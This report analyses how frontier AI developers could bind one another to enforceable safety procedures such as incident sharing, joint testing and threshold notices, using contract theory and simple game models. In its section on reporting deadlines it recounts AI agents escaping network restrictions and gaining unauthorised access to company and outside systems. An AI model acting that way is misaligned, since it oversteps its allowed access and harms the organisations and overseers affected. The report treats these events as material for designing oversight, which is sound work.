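# Enforceable process duties for safety cooperation among frontier AI developers

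## What a process duty is and how one can be judged

A process duty is a contractual obligation to carry out a stated procedure, such as sending a report within a deadline, whatever the result. An outcome duty is a contractual obligation to bring about a result, such as a model that causes no serious harm. Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. They compete for customers, staff and investment, but a catastrophe that began at one of them would harm the others too. They could owe process duties to one another and so cooperate on safety while they go on competing.

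Some of the interest in such arrangements comes from inside the industry. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and other executives said within days of one another that AI development needs to slow down, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). But each company can slow only its own pace, as Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues write in *Who Can Say No?* (2026). A company that pauses while the rest continue may lose its place at the frontier without making the world any safer.

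*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes this mechanism. If the largest reward goes to whoever finishes first, each company has a reason to move money from safety to speed, and the safety cuts can continue until winning is worth almost nothing. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports laboratory evidence consistent with this. Participants based their choices on the opponent's last move and on who was ahead, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more readily.

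Two economic models from 2026 bear on how much the companies could gain by acting together. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs progressing from the first AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. This takes 18 months if the labs race and 69 months if they follow a common rule on how much computing power each may put into research. If only one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow only part of the way. The inputs come from an illustrative scenario, so the direction of the result is more reliable than the number of months.

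*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives somewhat more reason to hope for restraint without a government. In its model, two firms choose how fast to advance their capabilities while safety knowledge grows at a fixed rate. Once capability exceeds safety, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. Both firms race if the risk is low and hold back for fear of disaster if it is high. At intermediate risk, racing and restraint are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest capabilities for a while, because a firm that starts racing can build a lead before its rival notices.

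So a developer might reasonably offer to take care if the others do. But none of them can show the others, let alone a judge, that it has taken care.

### Why promise a procedure

A contract between developers might include the clause "the model shall be safe" or the clause "a report shall be filed within 72 hours" of an incident.

An arbitrator (a private judge whom the parties appoint) would have little basis for judging compliance with the first clause. There is no agreed measure of safety for a model that millions of people use for purposes its developer never foresaw. If no harm has occurred by the hearing, the developer may have been lucky, or the harm may still be to come. If harm has occurred, the developer can reply that it did everything anyone knew how to do. For the second clause, the arbitrator needs to know when the developer learned of the incident and when the report arrived,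 and can then calculate the delay.

Scott and Triantis (2006), in *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design*, illustrate the difference with a seller who promises either a widget that weighs ten pounds or a widget "of merchantable quality". A court enforcing the promise about weight only has to choose between the parties' evidence of what the widget weighed. If the promise is about quality, the court must first decide which facts count as evidence of quality, with each side arguing for the facts that favour it, and then decide whether those facts are present. Because courts rely on self-interested parties for evidence rather than investigating for themselves, this extra decision is costly and gives the better-informed party room to mislead.

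Commercial contracts are full of vague terms such as "best efforts" and seem to work, but the case for such terms is weaker in AI safety, where there is little settled practice against which a court could measure good conduct. Scott and Triantis defend vague terms in commercial contracts because they cost little to draft, the parties pay to argue about them only if a dispute arises, and a court that looks back may know more than the parties knew when they signed. In *Contracting for Innovation*, Gilson, Sabel and Scott (2009) studied contracts in industries where the product changes constantly. They concluded that a phrase such as "good faith adjustment" remains as ambiguous to the judge as to the parties, and that the parties may act in bad faith when they establish the facts.

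Gilson and colleagues also describe a drawback of precision, which is that a hard term stays the same when circumstances change. A developer can comply with the 72-hour clause by filing two uninformative lines in the seventy-first hour. Drafters can help by listing what a report must contain, but they cannot anticipate every fact that will matter. A process duty secures only the procedure, so when the parties choose a procedure, they have to judge whether it will make anyone safer.

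Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety policy, and these policies also consist largely of procedures. A company that wrote its own policy can change it without anyone else's agreement. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) identifies this as a weakness of voluntary commitments, along with the risk that a company that spends money on safety will be undercut by rivals. If a procedure is in a contract, the other parties must agree before the company can weaken it.

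### What the parties know and what they can prove

Contract economists distinguish observable facts from verifiable ones. A fact is observable if the parties to a contract know it, even if they cannot prove it to anyone else. It is verifiable if one of them can prove it to a court, arbitrator or other neutral decision-maker at acceptable cost.

Tirole (1999), in *Incomplete Contracts*, describes a research unit that agrees to produce an innovation for a client. Neither can describe the innovation beforehand, because the purpose of the research is to discover it. When the work ends, both can see whether the innovation is useful, but the client can still refuse to pay the agreed price and act as though the unit had produced nothing of value. If the two are free to renegotiate, the client pays less than it promised, and no clause in the original contract can expose the pretence.

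The same problem can arise in safety testing. Suppose Lab A has promised Lab B "adequate testing" of each new model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Lab A gives its model three attempts at each task and no proper hacking tools, records a low score and releases the model. Engineers at Lab B know what comparable models can do with better tools, so they conclude from the score that the test was careless. Engineers at Lab A agree, and one of them says so privately, but nobody repeats it under oath. When Lab B goes to arbitration, Lab A produces logs showing that a test took place and an expert who testifies that three attempts was defensible because the field has no accepted number. To settle the matter, the arbitrator would have to order a new test, which would require access to Lab A's model and a team able to run it, and the labs would still dispute the method. The arbitrator therefore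 cannot find a breach, even though both labs know the test was careless.

If the contract had required fifty attempts per task, a listed set of tools, and logs deposited with a neutral party on the day of the test, the arbitrator could count the attempts. The labs would have done the hard thinking before either knew which of them would want a lenient reading.

Scott and Triantis call a fact nonverifiable when the cost of proving it at trial outweighs the benefit of the incentive that the clause creates. Verifiability is therefore a matter of degree, and the parties can partly influence it. Better record-keeping can make a fact verifiable by lowering the cost of proof. Higher stakes can also make it verifiable, because a party will pay for a long hearing over a dangerous model when it would not over a trivial one.

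### Four candidate duties

Four procedures come up most often as candidates for a contract between frontier developers.

- **Sharing incidents and near misses.** Each developer reports events in which an AI system, or an attack on one, caused harm or breached a safeguard, and also events that could have become harmful but did not; members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, already have an agreement on sharing some safety information.
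- **Testing under a joint evaluation protocol.** The developers agree who tests which model, with what access and methods, and who sees the results.
- **Giving threshold notice.** A developer tells the other parties, or a neutral body, that it expects to cross or has crossed a capability threshold, meaning a stated level of ability, for instance in cyberattack or automated AI research, at which extra precautions fall due.
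- **Following an escalation procedure.** When a stated danger sign appears, a fixed sequence of contacts, deadlines and decisions begins.

These duties differ considerably in how easily a developer could evade them, how much they would disadvantage it against competitors, and how much experience other industries have had with similar duties. This report therefore judges each duty on verifiability, competitive cost and precedent.

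### Verifiability

To establish a breach, the complaining party must prove that the duty was triggered and that the other party failed to perform it. A party that did perform will want to prove that it acted. The trigger, the act and the omission can differ sharply in how hard they are to prove, even within a single clause.

It is usually easy to verify that a developer has performed a required act. A developer that sends a report can show a receipt, and anyone can see a document it publishes. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which proposes new AI institutions, describes the release of promised documents as the easiest of a company's commitments to check. In that proposal, it is harder to check whether the company notified the authorities of a new model, gave outside assessors access to it, and kept its security at the promised level.

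The event that starts a reporting deadline is harder to define than it seems. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and evaluations got round network restrictions and compromised parts of the company's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. If a 72-hour deadline ran from the first sighting, a report in July would have been weeks late. If it ran from the moment somebody understood what the traffic meant, the same report would have been on time, but developers would have a reason to delay investigating. A workable clause has to start the clock at a recorded event, such as the first entry in a security log or the opening of an internal investigation.

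A process duty must define the events it covers with the same care. OpenAI knew of an incident involving a German wiki for weeks and kept it secret, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident', calls for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026). The company had signed a European Union code of practice with reporting deadlines, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, points out that the deadlines do not cover this kind of event. Even a complainant who had fully documented the delay could not have shown that OpenAI missed a deadline under the code.

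If a report is due every quarter, its absence is enough to prove a breach. But when a report is due only after a particular event, its absence may just mean that nothing happened, so the complainant must first prove that the event occurred. If it occurred inside the developer's own computers, the developer controls all the logs and witnesses. Failing to report an event that no outsider saw is therefore the hardest breach to prove. Outsiders may never learn of it unless there is a leak, a resignation or a victim who traces the damage back to the developer.

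Sometimes the developer does not know either. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that, after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own model evaluations and found three incidents, later four, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Before that search, it knew of no such incidents to disclose. A duty only to report would have allowed Anthropic not to search, and even given it an incentive not to.

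Contract drafters can partly address this. They can add a duty to search at fixed intervals, which is easy to check because it requires a scheduled act. They can replace silence with a signed quarterly statement that the search found nothing, which a later discovery can show to be false. And, as Scott and Triantis note, parties can assign the burden of proof in their contract, so a developer could have to show that it searched, rather than its rivals having to show that it didn't. These measures don't stop an employee from deleting the log, but they do mean that a developer determined to conceal a finding has to lie in writing and that more people inside the company will have to know.

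Rosenbacke and colleagues set a comparable standard for public answers about who controls an AI system. They want a named person, a date, a number that somebody else can measure, and a power to stop the system. That power must have been used or tested. The first three requirements apply directly to contract clauses.

### Competitive cost

Competitive cost is how much a duty disadvantages a firm relative to its rivals. A duty that burdens every developer equally may be expensive without changing which developers are ahead. Competitive cost has four parts, and a duty can be a minor burden in one and a ruinous burden in another.

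Most executives think first of the secrets they might reveal. A useful incident report explains how the system failed, which can reveal how the developer built it. A threshold notice shows rivals how far ahead the sender is, perhaps months before the product appears. The loss depends heavily on who reads the message, so a neutral recipient can reduce the loss by removing commercial detail.

Delay is easier to quantify. In Gan's calibration, moving one percentage point of a lab's computing power out of capability research delays the lab's arrival by about 0.11 months, or a little over three days, across the whole 18-month race. A duty that only diverts some computing power to tests therefore causes fairly little delay, whereas a duty to hold a finished model for two weeks while others examine it adds the full two weeks.

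Staff effort includes writing reports, searching records and hosting outsiders. ABC News reported that Amodei has committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. Staff have to supervise these evaluators and answer their questions. This work is a greater burden for a small developer than for Google, and it tends to fall on safety and security staff, who are the scarcest.

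Legal exposure is the least visible burden of a process duty. An injured customer's lawyer could use a candid report about a failure against the developer, and regular exchanges between competitors can attract the attention of competition authorities. A developer's lawyers may therefore advise against a duty that its engineers would accept.

The burden of a duty often matters most for the firm that has fallen behind. That firm has the least to lose by revealing its capabilities and the most to lose by waiting, and participants in the race experiment became less careful when they fell behind. A duty that the leader finds tolerable may therefore still fail with the developer in third place.

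### Precedent

Other industries have run confidential reporting schemes, shared inspections and agreed emergency procedures for decades, and their experience is more useful than any theoretical model. Whether it applies to AI depends on who took part and what made them comply.

A precedent's value as evidence depends partly on whether the parties were rivals. One of the fifty older mechanisms that Rosenbacke and colleagues collected is Toyota's cord, which any worker may pull to stop the production line. It shows that a company can protect people who call for a stop, but it is weak evidence about contracts between competitors, because the workers and managers belong to the same firm and no rival gains when the line stops. The inspections that the United States and the Soviet Union allowed at each other's missile sites from 1987 are closer in that respect because they involved bitter rivals,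 though the parties were states and had no shareholders.

Sanctions matter because a scheme without them can run on goodwill for years and then fail the first time honesty would seriously harm a member's interests. A long record of compliance may only mean that members had little to lose by complying. The most informative precedents are those in which a member had a strong reason to stay silent and spoke up anyway.

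Some industry schemes look private but depend on a regulator that could withdraw a licence, shield those who report from punishment, or impose something worse if the scheme collapsed. Developers who copied only the private part would not get the same result. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that banking supervision began as an agreement among the supervised banks and that statute made it binding later. They found that almost every case in their collection had a similarly modest start, with one party adopting one rule at one point without waiting for the rest. They therefore propose that a single laboratory publish its own arrangements first, with contracts and law to follow. The argument for beginning with a contract instead is that a firm acting alone bears the whole competitive disadvantage. Rosenbacke and colleagues chose a first step meant to keep that disadvantage small. The laboratory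 would record its decisions, name who holds each power, publish how long it takes to build a system and how long to check it, and state what limit it sets when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check. That costs money and invites scrutiny, but it does not require the laboratory to reveal its capabilities or to slow down.

### When a duty deters

A duty that passes all three tests still needs a reason for a firm to keep it when breaking it would pay. The usual condition is that the chance of detection, multiplied by the penalty, must exceed the gain from the breach:

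chance of detection × penalty > gain from breach

Suppose a developer could keep a large customer by staying quiet about an incident, and that its silence is worth $50 million. If one such silence in five is discovered, the expected penalty is 20% of the amount set in the contract, so that amount must exceed $250 million for silence to lose money on average. If only one in twenty is discovered, it must exceed $1 billion. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has good estimates for real incidents.

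A breach counts as detected here only if rivals can prove it. If rivals learn of half of all breaches and can prove two fifths of those, the chance of detection is 20%. If they learn of every breach but can prove none, the chance is zero, and no penalty is large enough to deter a breach. This is the careless test from earlier in numerical form.

Better drafting can also lower the penalty needed to meet this condition. If a duty to search and certify raised the chance of proof from 20% to 80%, the necessary penalty would fall to $62.5 million, with the gain still at $50 million. If reports left out customer names and technical detail, so that a developer gained only $10 million by staying silent, the necessary penalty would fall to $50 million even at the original 20%. Either change may be easier to negotiate than a $250 million penalty, which few boards would accept.

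Mistaken rulings, by contrast, raise the penalty needed. Suppose that an arbitrator wrongly penalises compliant developers 2% of the time. Compliance then lowers the chance of paying by 18 points, from 20% to 2%, and the penalty has to exceed about $278 million to have the same effect. A developer that complies also faces an expected loss of more than $5 million from signing. Vague triggers raise this error rate, so careful firms have as much reason as careless ones to insist on precise triggers.

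If a contract or pledge carries no penalty, only other losses can deter a firm from breaking it. This is true of the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, which President Trump called "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). A firm might, for example, lose customers. In the race model of *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), firms share the market in proportion to their speed, and a firm that others catch ignoring safety earns nothing in that round. If carelessness doubles a firm's speed, its market share against a careful rival rises from half to two thirds. Ignoring the cost of precautions, a chance of exposure above 25% then makes carelessness less profitable than care, even without a fine. But the result assumes that customers abandon the product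 completely, which they might do after a disaster but it is hard to imagine them doing because a notice reached a rival four days late.

Rivals can also punish a breach themselves, without a judge. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the threat that everyone will race in future can give each firm a reason to hold back now. A firm only has to observe a breach to carry out this threat, so it works even where proof is impossible. The sanction is crude because using it restarts the race, and it works worst when a developer can hide its progress long enough to build a lead. Firms that rely on it therefore need a dependable flow of information about one another. A braided contract would give them this, because it enforces the exchange of information and leaves the results to trust and reputation.

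## Contracts that enforce the exchange of information and leave results to trust

Three law professors, Ronald Gilson, Charles Sabel and Robert Scott, developed the idea of a braided contract to explain a trend that economic theory had not predicted. When a firm builds equipment or knowledge useful to only one partner, that partner can threaten to leave unless it gets better terms. Economists therefore expected firms to make such things in-house rather than contract for them, especially where technology changes fast. In 2009, Gilson and colleagues pointed out that firms in fast-changing industries were instead buying components and research from outside, under contracts that set detailed rules for exchanging information but did not necessarily oblige anyone to buy or sell anything.

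### Why courts and trust can both fail

Gilson, Sabel and Scott (2010), in *Braiding*, explain why joint research is hard to put under contract. Nobody knows at the start what the research will produce, so precise terms often turn out to be wrong, and the party that events have favoured can then demand large concessions before agreeing to change them. Vague terms are also risky, because a judge may measure the work by the wrong standard. Either way, both parties have reason to invest too little.

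The parties can also try to do without a court. A firm that feels cheated can stop doing business with its partner and warn third parties. Many people also return fair treatment for its own sake. In the experiments that Gilson and colleagues review, between 40% and 60% of subjects did so. But these informal sanctions work only if each side can tell what the other has done. When the work is new and the partners are strangers, an honest failure can look like laziness. The disappointed partner retaliates, the other sees an unprovoked attack and retaliates in turn, and the relationship collapses. The partners can prevent this by forgiving some apparent offences if such misjudgments are rare, but in very uncertain work they are too common for forgiveness to help.

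Adding a heavy penalty to an informal relationship can reduce cooperation. In one experiment, day-care centres began to fine parents who collected their children late, and more parents came late because they saw the fine as the price of extra care. In experiments closer to business, people offered lower prices and worked less hard once a third party could fine poor performance. Gilson and colleagues suggest that heavy penalties have this effect because they leave the parties knowing less about each other. When a party would be ruined by failing to perform, its performance doesn't show whether it is acting in good faith. It will also keep quiet about difficulties if admitting them could put it in breach.

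This seems to conflict with the deterrence condition, which calls for a large penalty whenever breaches are hard to prove. The conflict eases if the penalty applies only to withholding a report, because penalizing the failure itself would encourage developers to hide it. For example, a developer that would owe $250 million for hiding its model's escape from a test environment, but nothing for the escape itself, has a reason to report the escape.

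### How an enforced exchange creates trust

A braided contract places two enforceable duties on the parties. They must give each other certain kinds of information, at fixed intervals and in an agreed degree of detail, and they must follow a set procedure for disagreements. Under that procedure, important decisions need unanimous or nearly unanimous consent, and deadlocks go to more senior managers. The quality of the work and the success of the project are not enforceable and are left to the parties.

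The regular exchange shows each party how skilled the other is and whether it takes advantage when it could. It also lets the parties clear up a misunderstanding before either retaliates. Leaving becomes harder over time. After two years of joint work, a firm knows which of its partner's estimates to believe and who on the other side can solve a given problem, and it would have to learn all this again with a new partner. A firm that cheats and loses its partner bears what economists call a switching cost, so cheating becomes less attractive as the collaboration goes on. The parties therefore don't need to trust each other when they sign, because they can depend on the court at first and on the value of the relationship later.

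Firms could instead tie themselves together from the start, as members of a Japanese keiretsu (a group of allied companies) do by holding one another's shares. Gilson and colleagues doubt that this suits very uncertain work. They describe an American joint venture that one of its lawyers called a "haven for shirkers" because idle employees of both parent companies asked to transfer there. They call this evidence anecdotal, but the same could happen to a joint safety laboratory if rival developers staffed it with whoever they could spare.

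Weapons procurement offers some support from outside the original case studies. Jennejohn (2020), in *Braided Agreements and New Frontiers for Relational Contract Theory*, examined what the US Department of Defense calls alpha contracting. The government and a single supplier jointly write the statement of work, the request for proposals and the proposal. A joint committee oversees the process and refers major disputes to management. The two sides often have a long history and expect further business. They could have relied on that alone, as the navy and the builders of the warship *Monitor* did in 1862, but they set up the formal structure anyway. The department's studies concluded that it built trust, though the department was judging its own method.

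### The Pharmacopeia agreement

Gilson and colleagues analyse one example most closely, a November 1997 agreement between Pharmacopeia, a small drug-discovery company, and Bristol-Myers Squibb, a large drug maker. The two would search libraries of chemical compounds for promising drugs. Bristol-Myers Squibb would pay for the research and hold a licence to sell any resulting drugs.

Article 2 requires the parties to follow an annual research plan with stated benchmarks and to use "reasonable efforts", a vague standard that a court might struggle to apply. Its reporting and access duties are much more precise. Each party must report every quarter, open its research laboratory to visits from the other, and let the other inspect all data and research materials. A separate article requires each to disclose all inventions. An arbitrator would find it difficult to judge whether Pharmacopeia's chemists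 had tried hard enough, but could easily establish whether a quarterly report had arrived or a visitor had been refused entry.

Article 3 creates a steering committee with three members from each company. It meets quarterly, measures progress against the benchmarks, changes the plan where necessary, chooses the most promising compounds and keeps detailed records. All its decisions must be unanimous. If the members disagree, the question goes to a senior vice president at each company, and if those two disagree, to the two chief executives. The unanimity rule lets a member who has doubts insist on more evidence before the project moves on. Referring disputes upward discourages stubbornness, because few managers want to bring their chief executive a dispute they should have settled themselves.

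The research runs for three years, and the parties can extend it by up to two more. Either party can terminate the agreement if the other breaches it or becomes insolvent. Bristol-Myers Squibb can also end its funding if a dispute remains unresolved after people at three levels, including the chief executives, have reviewed the facts, but it must then pay a termination fee. Disputes that the chief executives cannot resolve go to mediation and then to binding arbitration before three experts.

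Further clauses apply if the research succeeds. Bristol-Myers Squibb pays royalties on sales and must make commercially reasonable efforts to develop the compounds. Its licence for a compound expires after a limited number of years unless it reaches milestones such as late-stage clinical trials. If Bristol-Myers Squibb loses interest or is not diligent, Pharmacopeia can terminate the licences and seek a licence to its partner's technology, on terms the two must negotiate in good faith. Gilson and colleagues consider these options essential to the exchange of information. Without them, success in the research would make each side more afraid that the other would take the product, so each would conceal more.

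This reading is limited because Gilson and colleagues chose the agreement for how clearly it shows the features of braiding, and they say that it is not typical of such contracts. They also call their explanation for the clauses a "just-so story", since the drafters probably arrived at them piece by piece.

### What judges and regulators have enforced

In 1997 the drug company Eli Lilly agreed with Emisphere Technologies to develop molecules that could carry protein drugs intact through the digestive system. Emisphere later complained that from 2000 Lilly had run secret projects using Emisphere's molecules with proteins outside the agreement, and that Lilly employees on the joint programme had passed confidential information to the secret team. In *Eli Lilly v. Emisphere*, a federal court in Indiana ruled in 2006 that Lilly had breached the contract. It held that by entering a close research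 relationship, Lilly had implicitly promised not to use the shared information outside the licence.

The court punished Lilly only for misusing what Emisphere had shared. Gilson and colleagues compare this with two other rulings it could have made. The court could have left Emisphere to sue over its patents, which would probably have brought it nothing, or held Lilly liable for failing to produce a working molecule. Gilson and colleagues call the court's approach "low-powered" enforcement, because it penalises a party that provably cheats on the exchange but leaves each party's effort and the project's success to informal sanctions.

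The term describes the duty that the court enforces and gives little indication of how severe the sanction is. Damages should in principle cover only what the victim spent in reliance on the collaboration, but Lilly also forfeited its investment in the joint project. A developer that signed a braided contract could therefore lose a great deal, though only if it knowingly did wrong. Developers would also be unwise to count on a judge to find an implied promise, as the court did here, when they can state in the contract what a recipient may do with a rival's report.

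The other main example, *FTC v. Intel*, was settled without a judgment. Intel gave computer makers technical details of its processors in advance so that they could design machines around them. In 1998 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, acted on complaints from three customers, Digital, Intergraph and Compaq. They alleged that Intel had withheld this information from them, or threatened to, to gain an advantage in disputes over their patents. In the 1999 settlement, Intel agreed not to withhold the information for this purpose but remained free to withhold it for other lawful business reasons.

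According to Gilson and colleagues, the settlement follows the same principle as the Lilly ruling, because it protects an existing exchange from abuse without forcing anyone into a joint project. It is an awkward precedent for AI, because it protected the exchange between Intel and its customers but did not require Intel to give the information to firms that already made competing processors. Intel's relationship with those firms most resembles the one between OpenAI and Anthropic.

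### Doubts about the theory

Jennejohn (2015), in *The Private Order of Innovation Networks*, analysed a broad range of alliance agreements, because a few selected contracts can make any theory look good. Many of the agreements lacked braiding terms in situations where the theory predicts them. Jennejohn argues that the theory considers only the risk that a partner will take advantage, while collaborators face several kinds of risk at once and drafters choose terms to suit the particular mixture. Jennejohn also disputes the theory's account of the courts, arguing that judges apply several legal doctrines together rather than only punishing parties who cheat, and that the contracts themselves often divide disputes by subject between private and public tribunals.

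The finding shows that firms often collaborate without braiding, but not that braiding fails where firms use it. A braided contract is therefore neither universal in innovation nor a complete design. It protects poorly against leaks, for example. Jennejohn's *Do Networks Govern Contracts?* (2022) points out that the business networks that spread news of a firm's bad conduct also carry its technical secrets to competitors. Firms in highly innovative markets used more formal contracts as they became better connected, although the usual theory of reputation predicts that they would need fewer.

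Hadfield and Bozovic (2016), in *Scaffolding*, raise the more basic question of whether a court needs to be involved at all. They interviewed people at thirty California businesses about an outside relationship that mattered to them. The twelve businesses that did not consider themselves innovative made little use of written contracts. The eighteen that considered themselves innovative drafted contracts carefully with lawyers, amended them and consulted them often. Yet almost none of these eighteen expected to sue, because litigation was too slow, cost too much and damaged both sides. Like the other twelve, they relied on reputation and the threat to end the relationship.

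Hadfield and Bozovic conclude that a formal contract can serve as scaffolding for informal sanctions. A firm will hesitate to punish a partner if it is unsure that others would agree the partner did wrong. In an old industry, firms can rely on custom to judge this. One clothing manufacturer knew without looking at any document what would happen if a customer cancelled an order halfway through production. New industries have no such customs, so firms turn to contract law. Lawyers on both sides can apply the same rules to the same words and usually agree on whether there was a breach. The sample was small, all twelve of the less innovative firms were small, and the researchers did not collect the contracts. They present the result as evidence that the practice exists and do not estimate how common it is.

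The disagreement affects how an agreement between AI developers should be drafted. If Gilson and colleagues are right, the agreement needs a tribunal that firms expect to use, at least in the early years. On the scaffolding account, clear definitions would achieve much of the effect even if no developer ever brought a case, because a developer that missed a deadline could no longer tell the others, its own staff or the press that it had kept its word. The two accounts are compatible, and precise drafting is worthwhile under both.

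### From partners to rivals

Pharmacopeia and Bristol-Myers Squibb each needed the other to make money from a drug. Frontier developers sell competing products to the same customers, so the theory does not automatically apply to them.

Some of the theory's premises hold for AI. Specifying a safe model in advance is at least as hard as specifying a new drug, and reports, committee meetings and visits are as easy to verify as they were in 1997. Developers can also learn from one another, as Anthropic did when it searched its own records after OpenAI's disclosure.

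The switching cost is much harder to reproduce among AI developers. Bristol-Myers Squibb could use what it learned about Pharmacopeia's chemists mainly to work with them, but an AI developer can use what it learns about a rival's engineers, methods and schedule to compete with that rival, even after leaving the agreement. Each quarter of candid exchange may therefore increase the temptation to quit. A developer that leaves does lose its rivals' future reports, but it still gets some of the safety that comes from their being careful, whereas Bristol-Myers Squibb could not have abandoned its project and still received part of the benefit.

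The rivals also have no shared gains to divide. The options in the Pharmacopeia agreement reassured each party that it would gain from success, so neither had to hide good news. If one AI developer pulls far ahead, the others can expect no licence or royalty, and the leader knows that they will regret having helped. Developers could try to write a similar clause, for instance by promising the others access to a safety technique that one of them discovers, but a contract to share the profits from frontier AI would be far more ambitious.

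Rival developers can use the unanimity rule to plan research, but it could do harm if they also used it to decide on urgent warnings. Delay hurts both companies about equally when six scientists are choosing a compound. But if a committee is deciding whether one member's new model is dangerous, delay benefits the member that wants to sell it, and that member could use its veto to keep the question open indefinitely.

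Gilson, Sabel and Scott (2013), in *Contract and Innovation*, argue that the form of an agreement also depends on how uncertain the market is and how many firms face similar circumstances. Two firms with unusual needs write their own contract, while many firms with the same problem tend to rely on common arrangements, such as the rules of a trade association. Five frontier developers would need ten contracts to cover every pair, and each developer would have to keep track of what it could tell to whom. A single agreement with common definitions would suit them better, although the clearest cases of braiding involve two parties.

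Rivals can still cooperate. *Pre-Competition* (Contreras and Vertinsky, 2016) describes research collaborations in the drug industry whose participants include many competitors. Hadfield and Bozovic interviewed an executive whose firm worked with a large company that regarded the smaller firm as one of its greatest strategic threats. Their contract stated the boundaries and what would follow if the smaller firm became a competitor, and the two kept working together. But a relationship between rivals may never become valuable enough to keep them cooperating without enforcement. AI developers would have to rely on the enforceable part of the contract for longer than the drug companies did, perhaps permanently.

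### A repeated game

A simple model shows how well trust alone could sustain sharing between two developers. Each quarter, each firm decides whether to share what it has learned about safety. Sharing lowers a firm's own payoff by 2, through staff time and lost secrets, and raises the other firm's by 5. If both share, each gains 5 − 2 = 3. A firm that cheats by withholding its information while the other shares gains 5 that quarter. Both firms keep sharing until one detects that the other has cheated, after which neither shares again and both get 0.

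The result depends on δ, the value to a firm today of a gain of 1 next quarter. δ is below 1 if the firm is impatient or if the arrangement might end for some outside reason.

If the other firm always detects cheating, a firm that cheats gets 5 once and nothing afterwards. An honest firm gets 3 now, 3δ next quarter, 3δ² the quarter after and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). Honesty is at least as good as cheating if 3/(1 − δ) is at least 5, so δ must be at least 0.4.

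Now let q be the chance that the other firm detects cheating in the quarter when it happens, and write c for the cost of sharing and b for the benefit of the other's sharing. Cheating once saves c today. With probability q it also destroys all future cooperation, which is worth δ(b − c)/(1 − δ) today. A firm therefore stays honest if

c ≤ qδ(b − c)/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) and collecting the terms in δ gives

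δ ≥ c/(c + (b − c)q)

If the other firm detects one case in five, the bound is 2/(2 + 3 × 0.2) = 2/2.6, or about 0.77. The same bound rules out cheating in every quarter, because a firm that has escaped detection faces the same choice again.

For a patient firm, δ is the chance that the arrangement survives until the next quarter. Cooperation can withstand a 60% risk each quarter of ending for outside reasons if detection is perfect, but only about a 23% risk if detection works one time in five.

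The cost of 2 is probably an underestimate for rivals. Suppose a firm loses 40 cents in business for every dollar its competitor gains. Giving the competitor something worth 5 then costs the firm another 2, and the total cost of sharing rises to 4.

| Chance of detecting a cheat | Lowest δ if sharing costs 2 | Lowest δ if sharing costs 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.57 | 0.89 |
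| 20% | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| 10% | 0.87 | 0.98 |

If the firm loses 60 cents on the dollar, sharing costs as much as it brings in, and the firm will not keep sharing, however patient it is. Removing commercial detail from reports may therefore help cooperation as much as catching more cheats.

The model leaves out the honest mistakes that made trust break down. Suppose each firm wrongly concludes in one quarter out of twenty that an honest partner has cheated. With a sharing cost of 2 and a one-in-five chance of detecting cheating, the lowest workable δ rises from 0.77 to about 0.90. A more forgiving rule would preserve cooperation longer after a false alarm but let more real cheating go unpunished.

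It also assumes that nobody knows when the game will end. If both firms knew which quarter would be the last, each would cheat in it, since no punishment could follow. Each would expect that and cheat in the quarter before, and so on back to the start. A developer that believes it will soon be permanently ahead of its rivals is close to this position, and its rivals may not know, because each firm's expectations are private. The businesses that Hadfield and Bozovic interviewed worried about this, and looked for signs that a partner was losing interest in how carefully it kept to the contract.

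Finally, every report in the model costs the same, whereas reporting a serious failure can cost a firm far more than reporting a routine one. Take a firm with a δ of 0.9 and a routine sharing cost of 2. Future cooperation is worth 0.9 × 3/0.1 = 27 to it. If its rival always detects cheating, the firm will send any report that costs no more than 27. If its rival detects one case in five, the limit falls to 5.4. Such a firm could report minor faults for years and still hide the first serious one, so an enforceable duty to report would add most when the failure is serious.

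## Sharing incidents and near misses

A duty to share incidents and near misses requires a developer to report any event that caused harm, breached a safeguard, or could have caused harm but did not. The developer must report the event within a fixed time, either to its rivals or to a neutral body that serves them all.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) collected the views of more than twenty industry leaders, officials and researchers. These experts ranked information and incident sharing, both between companies and with governments, second in importance among all the priorities they considered and sixth in cost-effectiveness.

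### Which events count

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines incidents as events that caused real-world harm or could have done so, and notes that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025. In a contract, the words "could have" would cause disputes. Almost any odd behaviour by a capable model could have caused harm in some circumstances, so a developer could always argue that the danger was too remote to report. The arbitrator would then have to choose between two sets of experts, as in the dispute over adequate testing.

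Drafters can require a developer to report whenever a model reaches a network, account or machine that its operators had not authorised it to use. Logs can usually show whether that happened, and nobody has to estimate what might have followed.

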